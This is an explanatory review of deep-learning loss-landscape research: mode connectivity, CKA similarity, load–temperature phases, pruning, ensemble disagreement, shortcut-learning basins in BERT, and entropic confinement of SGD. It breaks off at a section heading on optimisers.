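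The autoencoder's reconstruction error was 0.000007, compared with 0.004 and 0.5 for two standard methods of reducing dimensions. This suggests that the map represents the trained networks well, but the areas between them depend on how the decoder fills the gaps. A small error in the weights can also cause a large change in loss if it falls along a sharp direction. As a check, Mustaq and Tricoche plotted known low-loss paths on the map, along with networks whose neurons they had reordered to match others. The results agreed with earlier findings on connectivity and alignment. *Globscope* does not claim to predict test accuracy.

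The computation these methods need limits them to small networks or few dimensions. The autoencoder needs about 256 weights for every weight in the network it maps, so *Globscope* used up to 19 gigabytes of graphics memory and eight hours of training for networks of five million weights. A seven-billion-weight language model would need an autoencoder with about 1.8 trillion weights. In grid sampling, the number of loss evaluations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 11 points per direction, a two-dimensional slice takes 121 evaluations and a five-dimensional one takes 161,051.

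The map also depends on the solutions used to build it. If one training run in ten ends in a particular region, ten independent runs have a 35% chance of missing it. Changing the optimiser or learning rate could change those odds, but more runs won't find low-loss regions that training never reaches.

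## Does global structure predict test accuracy better than sharpness?

Yang and colleagues studied thousands of trained networks. For each training recipe, they compared test accuracy with the curvature at the solutions, the loss barrier along a curve between solutions, and the similarity of the solutions' outputs. Accuracy was highest where the solutions were flat, well connected and similar to one another. But in several experiments flatter solutions had lower accuracy, and in at least one, better-connected solutions did. Output similarity tracked accuracy most consistently, though perhaps only because networks that give the same outputs are usually correct.

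### Load and temperature

Yang and colleagues vary two quantities, load and temperature, whose names come from statistical physics. Load describes the amount and quality of the training data relative to the size of the network. They change it through the network's width, the number of training examples or the share of wrong labels. Temperature describes the noise in training, which rises with smaller batches and larger learning rates. They also count weight decay as a temperature, but it fits less well because it adds a penalty to the loss, not noise to the gradient.

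The main experiment uses ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 over a grid of widths and batch sizes, with a constant learning rate of 0.05, a weight decay of 0.0005 and no data augmentation. Training stopped once the loss changed by less than 0.0001 for five epochs in a row, or after 150 epochs. Each cell of the grid is the average of five runs from different random starting weights. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate during training, but that would change the temperature midway and make the comparison less clear, so a separate grid covers that case.

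They measured curvature by the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian, estimated on 200 random images. They used the plain versions of these measures, which can change when a network's weights are rescaled.

### Scoring connectivity

The curve between two solutions is the quadratic Bézier curve of Garipov and colleagues, with one trainable bend. If θ and θ′ are the solutions and γ(t) is the curve, then

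connectivity score = ½ (L(θ) + L(θ′)) − L(γ(t*))

Here t* is the point where the loss on the curve differs most from the mean of the two ends, in either direction. For image classifiers Yang and colleagues use the training error in per cent as L, so the score runs from −100 to 100. It has three cases:

- **Negative.** If both networks have 2% error and the curve climbs to 14%, the score is −12. There is a barrier, and the landscape counts as poorly connected.
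- **Positive.** If both networks have 30% error and the curve dips to 22%, the score is +8. The networks between the two ends are better than the ends, so training stopped short of a good solution.
- **Near zero.** The error along the curve stays close to its value at the ends, and the landscape counts as well connected.

A mode connectivity score near zero is a good sign only if the two networks at the ends of the curve perform well. Two networks that perform at chance, joined by a curve of networks that also perform at chance, would score zero too.

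A negative score may also reflect a failed search for a low-error curve. Yang and colleagues trained each curve for 50 epochs and evaluated it at five points. Other learning rates and a second trainable bend gave similar maps, but "poorly connected" in their results means that a simple low-error curve is hard to find.

### Scoring similarity

CKA similarity compares two networks' outputs on the same m images. Let F be a table of one network's output probabilities, with a row for each image, and let F′ be the same table for the other network. Then

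CKA = C(F, F′) / √(C(F, F) · C(F′, F′)), where C(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀ H YYᵀ H) / (m − 1)²

Each entry of the matrix XXᵀ corresponds to a pair of images and is large when the network gives the two images similar, confident outputs. H is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/m, and multiplying by it subtracts the row and column averages. C multiplies the two networks' centered matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. CKA is close to 1 when both networks give similar outputs to the same pairs of images.

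For networks with a single output, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of outputs. If one network outputs (1, 1, −1, −1) on four images and the other outputs (1, 1, −1, 1), they differ on one image and CKA is 1/3.

Two networks that both fit the training images perfectly will look alike on those images, whatever they have learned. Yang and colleagues therefore computed CKA on 640 blends, each an average of two training images with nearly equal weights. When they instead used training images with slight pixel noise, CKA was less informative among networks with almost zero training loss.

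CKA depends only on the networks' outputs, so it is exactly 1 for two copies of a network that differ only by reordered neurons or rescaled layers. The distance between the networks' weights can be nonzero for such copies, and it tracked accuracy less well.

### The phases

Two fairly sharp boundaries divide the grid of widths and batch sizes. At one, the Hessian shrinks and the training loss falls more than tenfold. At the other, the connectivity score changes from negative to zero or positive. Yang and colleagues call the four areas phases and use CKA to split the fourth in two.

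| Phase | Training loss | Curvature | Connectivity score | CKA | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | Negative | Low | Below IV-B |
| II | High | High | Positive | Low | Below IV-B |
| III | Almost zero | Low | Negative | Above I and II | Below IV-A |
| IV-A | Almost zero | Low | Near zero | Above III | Above III |
| IV-B | Almost zero | Low | Near zero | Highest | Highest |

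The results are colour maps, which show how the phases rank by accuracy but not a typical accuracy for each. The table's CKA ranking holds for the main grid, and the change from IV-A to IV-B is gradual. Phase II is an awkward case because its networks count as well connected, although their positive score reflects poor training.

The same phases appeared when the learning rate fell during training, and when learning rate or weight decay replaced batch size as the temperature. They also appeared on CIFAR-100, on a dataset of house numbers, and with a VGG-11 network. Lowering the learning rate during training improved accuracy most at widths near the connectivity boundary. Yang and colleagues conjecture that noisy early training lets a network explore, which helps most when a good region is only just within reach and helps little once the landscape is very well connected.

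### Where curvature and accuracy part company

Phases III and IV-A supply the simplest comparison. Their Hessian eigenvalues are almost the same, yet the networks in IV-A are more accurate.

In a second case, Yang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the training labels with wrong ones, which lowers the quality of what a network can learn. The Hessian hardly changed, and at low temperatures it became small whether or not most of the labels were right. But connectivity and CKA both got worse as the share of wrong labels grew.

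When weight decay was used as the temperature, wide networks trained with very little weight decay had an extremely small Hessian trace. Since weight decay generally improves accuracy on new data, the small trace is a misleading sign of good test accuracy here.

The last two cases are weaker evidence against flatness in general than against the plain Hessian. Under the cross-entropy loss, the plain Hessian, like adaptive sharpness, shrinks as a network becomes more confident, even if its decisions stay the same. A network that has memorised wrong labels can be as confident as one that has learned right ones, and low weight decay can raise confidence by letting the class scores grow. A measure that first normalises the class scores might behave better. Yang and colleagues did not test one, but such a measure also failed to predict generalisation in the transformer experiments of Andriushchenko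 and colleagues.

They think sharpness succeeded earlier because researchers mostly studied reasonably good networks trained on reasonably good data. Within that narrow range, they suggest, the link between sharpness and generalisation "may be correlative and not causative".

### More data breaks connectivity too

Next they varied the size of the CIFAR-10 training set by a factor of ten. More data raised test accuracy, but it also made the Hessian larger and the connectivity score worse. At a fixed width, predicting from either measure would therefore suggest that more data lowers test accuracy. Only CKA improved along with accuracy.

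Similarly, adding random noise to the pixels of each image lowered CKA but left the connectivity score near zero, however strong the noise was.

Yang and colleagues do not think this counts against connectivity. In their account, a wider network makes the landscape better connected, while more data strengthens the signal that draws separate runs towards the same function, so the two measures reflect different shortages. A negative connectivity score suggests that the network is too small or its labels too poor. If the score is near zero and the Hessian is small, low CKA suggests that the network needs more good data. A large Hessian or a large positive score suggests that training has not converged.

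This is a sensible diagnostic scheme, but it implies that connectivity does not rank networks by accuracy when the training set changes size. It also needs several trained networks for each recipe. Yang and colleagues count it as an advantage that both scores come from training data alone. But anyone who can hold back some labelled examples can estimate test accuracy directly and with less computation, so the scores are more useful for explaining accuracy than for measuring it.

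### When fitting the training data exactly hurts

When 10% of the labels are wrong, the accuracy map shows a band of networks with low test accuracy along the boundary where the training loss collapses. Crossing this band by widening the network or lowering the temperature makes test accuracy fall and then recover. Yang and colleagues interpret this double descent as the unstable behaviour that physicists expect at the boundary between two phases.

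For some narrow networks, accuracy did not recover enough. At a fixed width that passes through phase III, the small-batch, noisy runs in phases I and II had the best test accuracy, even though those networks were sharp and had not fitted their training data. The networks in phase III had almost zero training loss and a smaller Hessian, but they did worse. Selecting the less sharp networks would therefore have meant selecting the less accurate ones. CKA would have been a better guide, because on these noisy labels it could be lower in phase III than in phases I and II.

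Yang and colleagues attribute phase III's poor performance to too little exploration, since those networks had a low temperature throughout training. They observed this only with constant learning rates. They recommend training once at a low temperature and computing the connectivity score. If the score is near zero, training to zero loss is safe. If it is strongly negative, training to zero loss may reduce accuracy, and a wider network, a noisier start or an earlier stop can help.

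Translation models were their most extreme case. They trained six-layer transformers on 4,000 pairs of German and English sentences, with embeddings (lists of numbers, one list for each word fragment) of up to 512 entries. The score was negative at every size. Stopping each run at its best point improved test results considerably, as they would expect from their advice. They conclude that a width of 512 is still too small for this task, and that the whole grid lies in phase I.

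The advice about stopping is better supported than the conclusion about the landscape. Dropout and early stopping were already known to help translation models, and the "best moment" in this experiment was chosen using the test results, so it shows the most that early stopping could gain. The evidence for barriers is weaker because the translation experiments measured them in loss instead of error, and similar searches have previously missed paths between small transformers.

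### Choosing settings for pruned networks

A score that can guide a decision is more useful than one that only matches accuracy in hindsight. In *A Three-regime Model of Network Pruning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a score could guide pruning, which removes most of a trained network's weights, usually the smallest, and retrains the rest. The standard advice is to train the full network to completion before pruning it.

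They trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, pruned them to between 5% and 80% of their weights, and retrained them. The share of weights remaining acts as the load. The temperature is set during the initial training, before pruning, where fewer passes through the data or smaller batches mean a higher temperature. To measure connectivity, they retrained two copies of each pruned network with different batch noise and looked for a barrier in training error on the straight line between them, as Frankle and colleagues had done.

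Zhou and colleagues found three regimes. Heavily pruned networks often had a barrier between the two copies (regime I). They used CKA to divide the networks without a barrier into those whose copies had less similar outputs (II-A) and those whose copies had more similar outputs (II-B). Test error, normalised for each pruning level, was typically highest in regime I and lowest in II-B.

The direction of the best adjustment depends on the regime. Heavily pruned networks in regime I improved when the first stage was noisier or shorter, while lightly pruned networks did best with full training. This gives a simple rule:

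1. Train the full network with ordinary settings, prune it and retrain two copies.
2. Compute the connectivity score of the copies.
3. If it is below −0.05, raise the temperature of the first stage. Otherwise leave it alone.

The exact cut-off hardly matters, because the score drops abruptly from near zero to below −0.4 at the boundary. Starting from 160 passes, the rule flagged networks pruned to 5%, 7% and 10% of their weights, and stopping the first stage early lowered their test error. It did not flag those at 14%, 20% and 40%, which did better with full training. The rule also worked when batch size was the temperature and when width was the load. It needs one full training run, while trying both options needs at least two.

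SAM, a training method designed to find flat solutions, behaved like another source of temperature. A large SAM radius cut test error at densities of 5%, 7% and 10% but raised it slightly at 20%, 40% and 80%. When Zhou and colleagues chose the radius that gave the highest CKA, they got the lowest test error at every density. So whether training for flatness helped here depended on a global property, which would be hard to explain if flatness alone determined test error.

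The Hessian did little to separate the regimes. Zhou and colleagues point out that most pruned networks cannot fit the training data, so they never reach the flat phases. That makes pruning an unfavourable test of sharpness as a predictor. The experiment also leaves causation open, because the rule changes the temperature and not the connectivity. A barrier between the copies could result from unstable training after a network loses most of its weights.

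### Networks that solve equations

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, applied the approach to scientific machine learning. Some of their models are physics-informed neural networks, which take a position and a time as input and output the solution of a differential equation there. The loss measures how badly the output violates the equation at a set of chosen points. Their grids vary the difficulty of the equation and either the amount of data or the number of points.

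Three regimes appeared across five families of models. In the first, training loss and test error are both low. In the second, which usually occurs with hard equations, both are high. In the third, which usually occurs with little data, the network fits its training data but has high test error. These regimes are defined by thresholds on the training and test errors, so unlike Yang's phases, they cannot show whether a landscape measure predicts test error. They do allow a check on how curvature behaves in each regime.

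Curvature misled in both directions:

- **Deceptive sharpness.** In networks trained on a moving wave, the largest Hessian eigenvalue climbed steeply while the loss was falling fastest. In models that learn to solve Poisson's equation, some of the best-trained networks had larger eigenvalues than the poorly trained ones.
- **Deceptive flatness.** On a hard reaction–diffusion equation, training stalled on high plateaus where the loss was large and the curvature small.

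The second finding is less surprising, since no defender of flat minima claims that a flat region with high loss is good. The first weakens the case for flatness more, although Wen et al. and others had already found that the data and architecture matter.

In the same work, Wang and colleagues trained two networks on the moving-wave equation, one with an ordinary optimiser and the other with a method that enforces the equation more strictly. A Bézier curve joined the two networks, and they appeared to share a basin in the training loss, but their test errors were very different because the first network had missed the fine structure of the wave. Its training loss was already low, but Wang and colleagues conclude that only a sufficiently low loss gives a physically accurate solution. Tian and colleagues had also seen test loss rise along paths of low training loss.

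### Agreement between runs

Of these measures, CKA has the most consistent record of predicting test accuracy, but it has the least to do with the shape of the landscape because it depends on the functions that training finds. Disagreement, a simpler measure of the same kind, is the share of inputs on which two networks predict different classes.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds and measured how often each pair disagreed on unlabelled test images. If two networks each have a test error of 10%, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the images. In practice, the disagreement rate nearly equalled the test error. For ResNet-18 variants on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, test error was 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate when the paired networks differed only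 in their starting weights or in the order of training examples. The R² and rank correlation τ between disagreement and test error were both generally above 0.85. They fell to about 0.7 and 0.6 respectively when the comparison covered only networks trained with data augmentation or only those trained without it.

That is far better than the best sharpness measure in the earlier study, which scored 0.484, but the two tests are not equivalent because disagreement uses unlabelled test inputs and sharpness does not.

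Jiang and colleagues explain the match between disagreement and test error by calibration. Suppose we train the same network many times, and on some group of images 80% of the runs answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". Two random runs disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the runs taken together are well calibrated, 80% of these images are cats and the rest are dogs, so a random run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. The same reasoning applies to every group of images, so average disagreement equals average error. Why independently trained networks should be calibrated in this way remains unexplained.

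Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is close to circular. It needs calibration so strong that the equality follows almost at once, and checking a set of networks for that calibration requires the labels the method was meant to avoid. Their experiments also show calibration getting worse as disagreement rises, even on ordinary test data. In the cat example, if only 60% of the images were cats, the error would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44 while disagreement stayed at 0.32. Disagreement would therefore underestimate error just where the networks are least reliable. Jiang and colleagues added a caveat to their final version after reading a draft of this criticism. Their own tests on a change of image style also had exceptions, for example when pretrained networks were trained on photographs and tested on sketches.

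These objections limit disagreement as an estimate of test error, but the two still correlate, which is enough to give a simple explanation for CKA's success. Networks that agree on new inputs tend to have low error, and CKA was measured on blends of training images, which neither network had seen. Consistent with this, CKA was less informative when Yang and colleagues measured it too close to the training images.

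CKA and disagreement can differ. A network that swapped the labels "cat" and "dog" on every image would have a CKA of 1 with the original but disagree with it on every image. Networks trained on the same labels would not do this, and Wang and colleagues list disagreement as an alternative similarity measure in the same framework.

### Ensembles and the same phases

Disagreement also governs how much an ensemble gains. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, divide the average disagreement between networks by their average error. They also define the improvement rate, which is the fraction of the average error that a majority vote removes. For K classes, they prove that

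ratio ≥ improvement rate ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) × ratio − (3K − 4)/K

The proof needs the mild condition that, roughly, inputs on which slightly under half of the networks are wrong are at least as common as inputs on which slightly over half are. With ten classes, the lower limit on the gain is 1.8 × ratio − 2.6, so the ratio alone guarantees a gain only when disagreement exceeds about 1.44 times the error. The limits are loose, but in six of eight experimental settings the measured gain rose almost linearly with the ratio, with a correlation of at least 0.96.

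Theisen and colleagues trained ensembles of five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 over a grid of widths and batch sizes, and found the same phases as Yang and colleagues. Every ensemble with a ratio of disagreement to error below 1 consisted of networks that fit the training data exactly, and these ensembles gained much less from voting. The ratio was large at the boundary where networks first fit the data exactly, then dropped quickly. This agrees with the results of Jiang and colleagues, whose networks fit the training data almost perfectly and had disagreement between about 0.77 and 1 times their error.

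Separate runs of a wide, well-trained network therefore make many of the same mistakes, so adding a second copy helps little. This holds regardless of the loss at the weights between the runs.

### What connectivity adds to similarity

If agreement between runs explains CKA, the case for landscape geometry depends on the connectivity score. Yang and colleagues' evidence for that score is weaker than their overall claim. In the main grid, CKA is already lower in phase III than in phase IV, so it could have separated the two without any connectivity curves. They also report that they never saw a landscape with similar outputs and poor connectivity, so high CKA came with good connectivity in their data, but they still require both for what they call a globally nice landscape. They compare colour maps and do not calculate how much of the variation in accuracy each measure explains once the others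 are known.

The pruning rule is the best evidence that connectivity is useful by itself, because the connectivity score alone was enough to tell which way to change the temperature. But the straight-line barrier between two copies of one pruned network only measures how far batch noise can push them apart, not whether all good solutions are connected.

All of this evidence is correlational. Width, batch size and label noise each change several things at once, and a wider network could be more accurate for reasons unrelated to its better connectivity. Yang and colleagues raise this objection against sharpness, but it applies equally to their own measures. Researchers have at least tried to change sharpness directly, in experiments such as those with SAM.

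The range of networks is also narrow. Most of the grids use small residual networks on CIFAR-10, and the few transformers are small by current standards. Zhou and colleagues repeated their pruning experiment on a translation transformer trained on 1.28 million sentence pairs, and fewer passes again helped at low densities and hurt at high ones, but they reported translation quality, not connectivity. Yaoqing Yang and Michael Mahoney co-wrote the original study and the follow-ups on pruning, ensembles and scientific models, so no independent group has yet tested the phases. The disagreement result does come from a separate group, but it supports only the part of the claim about similar outputs and doesn't address barriers.

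## If good solutions are connected, why do training runs end up behaving differently?

Networks that fit the same data and have almost the same test accuracy can still follow different rules, and the difference may appear only on unusual inputs. Low-loss paths join many of these networks, so networks in the same connected region can behave differently. It is also unclear why training, once it reaches one part of the region, doesn't move along these paths to other parts.

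### Same accuracy, different rules

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) studied 100 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. A classifier that only checks for shared words gets the second case wrong because the words are almost the same. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

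For every pair of copies, Juneja and colleagues measured the validation loss along the straight line between them and computed the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of that line. If the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.5, the ordinary barrier is zero because no point is higher than the ends. The convexity gap is 0.15 because the middle point is 0.15 higher than the points on either side of it.

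This measure sorted the copies into two basins, a main group and a group of 12 that seemed to match words and ignore sentence structure. On ordinary questions, average accuracy was 84.4% in the main group and 83.9% in the word-matching group. On trick questions, where the second sentence reuses the words of the first but does not follow from it, accuracy was 30.1% and 9.6%. Both groups scored below the 50% expected from guessing because they usually judged, wrongly, that the second sentence followed from the first.

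The main group also had a shortcut, which was to accept most second sentences that were a grammatical unit of the first, as in "If the dog barked, the cat ran" and "The dog barked". The word-matching copies did better on these questions, probably because they had not learned enough grammar to be misled by it.

Sharpness predicted accuracy on the trick questions poorly, as Andriushchenko and colleagues also found for BERT, and the basin predicted it much better. However, the plain distance between two copies' weights also separated the groups well, so distance might explain the difference rather than the basin. The groups also differed on ordinary questions by more than copies usually vary.

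Juneja and colleagues easily connected the two basins with curved paths along which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant, but the loss on trick questions peaked along the way. More training did not merge the groups. In a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, copies near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group, while copies well inside either group moved closer to its centre.

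It is unclear how common such basins are. On a grammar task, only one of 48 copies stood apart. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear groups. The groups also largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's final layer by itself before fine-tuning the whole model.

### Planting a shortcut

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, controlled which rule a network learned by adding an easy cue to its training images. In one dataset, CIFAR-10 images contain a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position depends on the class, so a network can identify the class from the box and ignore the picture. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input, such as moving the box or replacing the picture, leave both unaffected.

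The researchers trained some ResNet-18 networks on images with the box and others on images without it. Bézier curves connected the two kinds of network at low loss, but straight lines did not, even after their neurons were reordered. The curves worked only on the kind of data used to find them. When the researchers moved the box or replaced the picture, performance along the curve was no longer constant.

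*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* conjectures that if no straight low-loss path joins two solutions, even after allowing for weight symmetries, the networks must use different mechanisms to make their predictions. The paper shows this for a simple model with one hidden layer. The conjecture is harder to test on ordinary networks. Barriers remain between ResNets trained from different seeds even after alignment, but this could be because the networks use different mechanisms or because the search missed a better alignment. In some special cases, networks that use different mechanisms can still be joined by a straight low-loss path. For example, such a path can join two solutions of a linear model even if they rely on different inputs.

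The conjecture suggests that fine-tuning will not remove a shortcut if it leaves the network in the same basin. Lubana and colleagues tested this by taking networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the box on 60% of the images and fine-tuning them on 2,500 images without it. Their own method adds two terms to the usual loss. One raises the loss, up to a limit of 1, at random points on the straight line back to the original network. The other moves the network's average internal representations of each class, with and without the box, closer together. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

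| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the usual place | Box moved at random | Picture replaced, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Leaving the basin | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

A network that ignores the box should score about the same in the first three columns and about 10% in the last, where only the box matches the class. The method that leaves the basin comes close to these scores. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the best accuracy on clean images, but the network still relies on the box.

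Both extra terms were necessary. One raises a barrier that drives the network away from its old rule, and the other selects the rule that replaces it. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100, where the box's colour and position together indicate the class. With boxes on 60% of the training images, the fine-tuned network scored 42.7% without the box and 65.0% with it, so it still used the box.

### Why separate runs make good ensembles

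Different behaviour can also be useful. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained from different random starting weights, and the average is usually more accurate than any one member. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared such networks with ones sampled from around a single solution, which take less compute to produce. The samples came from moving the weights in random directions, switching off random neurons, or drawing weights from one of two Gaussian distributions fitted to the last part of the training run.

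A useful ensemble member is accurate but makes different mistakes from the others. For example, if two ten-class networks are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18.9% of images. Independently trained networks came closer than the samples did to the disagreement expected from independent mistakes, but did not reach it. Their advantage was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

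Fort and colleagues also showed their CIFAR-10 networks pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured how much the predicted probabilities differed within each set of five networks, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the predictions are the same. The divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, about 0.15 both for snapshots of one run and for random moves away from its solution, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two Gaussians. Sampling around one solution therefore produced networks with different weights but fairly similar behaviour.

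Like Garipov and colleagues, they found that predictions change along a low-loss path between two solutions even though accuracy barely changes. Both the starting weights and the order of the training examples made runs differ, and the starting weights had the larger effect.

The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still uses this account to explain why ensembles work, and describes their members as solutions separated by high-loss barriers. Those barriers lie along the straight lines between solutions but not along the curved paths. The survey adds that ensembles of five networks are common and that the gains diminish beyond five.

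### How noise can confine a network

SGD's noise never quite stops moving the weights, so it might be expected to carry a network along low-loss paths to other solutions. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, argue that differences in curvature along the paths prevent this. Their simplest example has two weights, x and y, and the loss

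V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

The loss is zero wherever x = 0, so the solutions form a straight valley floor. The weight y is the position along the valley, and g(y), which is always positive, is the curvature across it. Random noise of strength T moves both weights. In SGD, T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

Nothing on the valley floor itself pushes y in either direction. The noise, however, keeps the network slightly off the floor, and there the walls matter:

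1. The loss pulls x back towards the floor with force −g(y)x while the noise pushes it away. The two balance when the average of x² is T/g(y).
2. The force along the valley is −½ g′(y) x², where g′(y) is the rate at which the curvature changes. Where the valley narrows, this force pushes y back towards the wider part.
3. If x settles much faster than y moves, its average can replace x² in the force, which becomes −(T/2) g′(y)/g(y).
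4. This is the force that an ordinary slope would produce if the loss along the valley were (T/2) ln g(y).

Di Carlo and colleagues' formula omits the factor of ½ in step 2, so their effective loss is T ln g(y), twice as large. This doesn't change the conclusion that the force points towards flatter places and grows with the noise. Physicists call this kind of force entropic. It arises because a wide part of the valley has more room for random movement than a narrow part, and it vanishes without noise.

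After a long time, the probability of finding the network at position y is proportional to e^(−½ ln g(y)) = 1/√g(y). The network is therefore half as likely to be found where the valley is four times as curved. A network has many directions that curve, and their factors multiply. If fifty directions are each four times as curved in the middle of a path as at its ends, the network is 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times less likely to be found in the middle than at the ends. A loss barrier of height 35T would have about the same effect.

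If a single direction becomes 100 times as curved, a training run is only ten times less likely to be there. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is therefore a poor measure of an entropic barrier, which depends more on whether curvature rises in many directions at once.

The noise strength cancels out of these odds, so as long as the loss is exactly constant, extra noise changes how fast the network moves but not where it is likely to end up. If the loss varies along with the curvature, more noise gives curvature more influence relative to loss, and the network can move to a flatter region with slightly higher loss.

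The two-weight network f(x) = abx shows that this force does not always separate solutions. The positive branch of its solution curve is flattest in the middle, at (1, 1), so evenly spread noise would draw the network there from both sides. For an entropic barrier to form, the curve would have to be sharper in the middle than at the ends.

### Curvature along low-loss paths

Di Carlo and colleagues found that arrangement in Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. They joined the solutions with AutoNEB, and the loss along the resulting paths was often lower than at the ends. The largest Hessian eigenvalue and the trace both rose sharply towards the middle. The leading eigenvalues, estimated from 1,024 training examples, all rose together, which is the pattern that matters most in the simple model. These results agree with Fort and Jastrzebski's earlier finding that low-loss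 paths have more steep directions in the middle than at the ends.

Curvature could be higher in the middle of the path just because the loss is lower there. Di Carlo and colleagues reply that the loss drops near the ends and then stays about constant, while the curvature keeps rising toward the middle.

To observe the force directly, they placed networks partway along a path and trained them with a modified form of SGD:

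1. Take 15 ordinary SGD steps.
2. Move the weights to the nearest point on the path.
3. Repeat.

Moving the networks back to the path after every step would remove the effect, because the force comes from noise building up over several steps. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, and those that started farther from that end took longer. Smaller batches and larger learning rates made them return faster, as expected if noise drives the drift. Close to the end, the networks moved uphill in loss. The force was stronger with momentum and with the optimiser Adam.

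They also repeated the splitting experiment of Frankle and colleagues, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. As the shared part of training grew longer, the loss barrier disappeared quickly, but a bump in curvature remained. Measured by the ratio of the highest to the lowest value on the line between the two trained networks, loss varied more than curvature after an early split, and curvature varied more after a late one. Results with ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 were similar. Loss barriers may therefore matter most early in training, and entropic barriers later, when the network is settling into a smaller area.

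This explanation depends on how curvature varies in the region between solutions. Most studies of sharpness compare curvature at the solutions themselves, which cannot reveal that variation. The rescaling objection also has less force here, because SGD moves through the actual weights, so the ordinary Hessian is the relevant one for explaining where it goes.

Part of the bump may still come from the size of the weights. Wide ResNets normally use batch normalisation, which makes the loss independent of the scale of many layers' weights. Halving the squared length of such a layer's weights doubles its curvature. Tian and colleagues had to rescale the weights along their paths to stop them from shrinking. If AutoNEB's paths also pass through smaller weights, the force on SGD is still real, but we can infer little from the higher curvature about the functions along the path.

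Di Carlo and colleagues note several limits of their analysis. SGD's noise is neither evenly spread nor Gaussian, so the simple model is only a guide. An entropic barrier makes a crossing very unlikely but not impossible. A great many low-loss paths also connect two solutions, and AutoNEB and straight lines may favour certain kinds. Neither method looks for flat paths, so the rise in curvature along a path is only an upper bound on the smallest rise possible, just as a measured loss barrier is only an upper bound on the lowest barrier. A search that penalised curvature as well as loss might find an easier route.

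In the drift experiment, SGD left the path and moved in other directions without the step that returns the weights to it. The experiment therefore measures the force along a path but doesn't show where an unconstrained network would go.

Di Carlo and colleagues also suggest that entropic barriers keep SGD away from solutions that overfit, even when low-loss paths lead to them. This would explain why long training often does little harm, but they did not test the idea. The BERT basins would be a natural place to test it, since low-loss curves there join networks that follow different rules. Juneja and colleagues reported the loss along those curves but not the curvature.

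### Sensitivity at the start of training

Confinement explains why a run stays near the solution it reaches, but not why two runs reach different solutions. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how small a difference is enough to separate them:

1. Train a network for some number of steps.
2. Make a copy and change its weights slightly.
3. Train both to the end with the same batches and the same random alterations of the images.
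4. Measure the loss barrier on the straight line between the finished networks.

The change happens only once, unlike the batch noise in the splitting experiment, and it can be much smaller or larger than ordinary training noise.

Kwok and colleagues found that a tiny change to a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only a very large change, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced a barrier. The direction of the change hardly mattered at the start, since random changes and changes along a batch gradient both produced large barriers. The sensitivity therefore comes mainly from the state of the untrained network.

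Weight matching did not reduce the barriers, which suggests that the copies learned different functions, not the same function with its neurons reordered. A better alignment method might reduce them, but Kwok and colleagues think this is unlikely. The networks' internal representations also differed more after larger and earlier changes.

Lower early learning rates, larger batches, and a wider, shallower network made training more stable. Combining lower early learning rates with the wider network helped further, but changes made at the start of training still produced barriers. The comparison with chaos is loose. If training behaved like a simple chaotic system, the distance between the copies and the barrier would both grow exponentially, and neither did.

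Pretrained networks were far more stable than untrained ones, though more pretraining did not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 pretraining steps. In two of the tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They saw a similar trend when they fine-tuned OLMo, an open language model, on maths problems. This seems to conflict with the result for RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT and showed no clear basins. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training settings, so its longer pretraining may not be why it showed no clear basins.

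Sensitivity can be useful for building a varied ensemble. Averaging the predictions of a network and its altered copy worked better when their representations were less alike, except for a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

### Different optimisers, different regions

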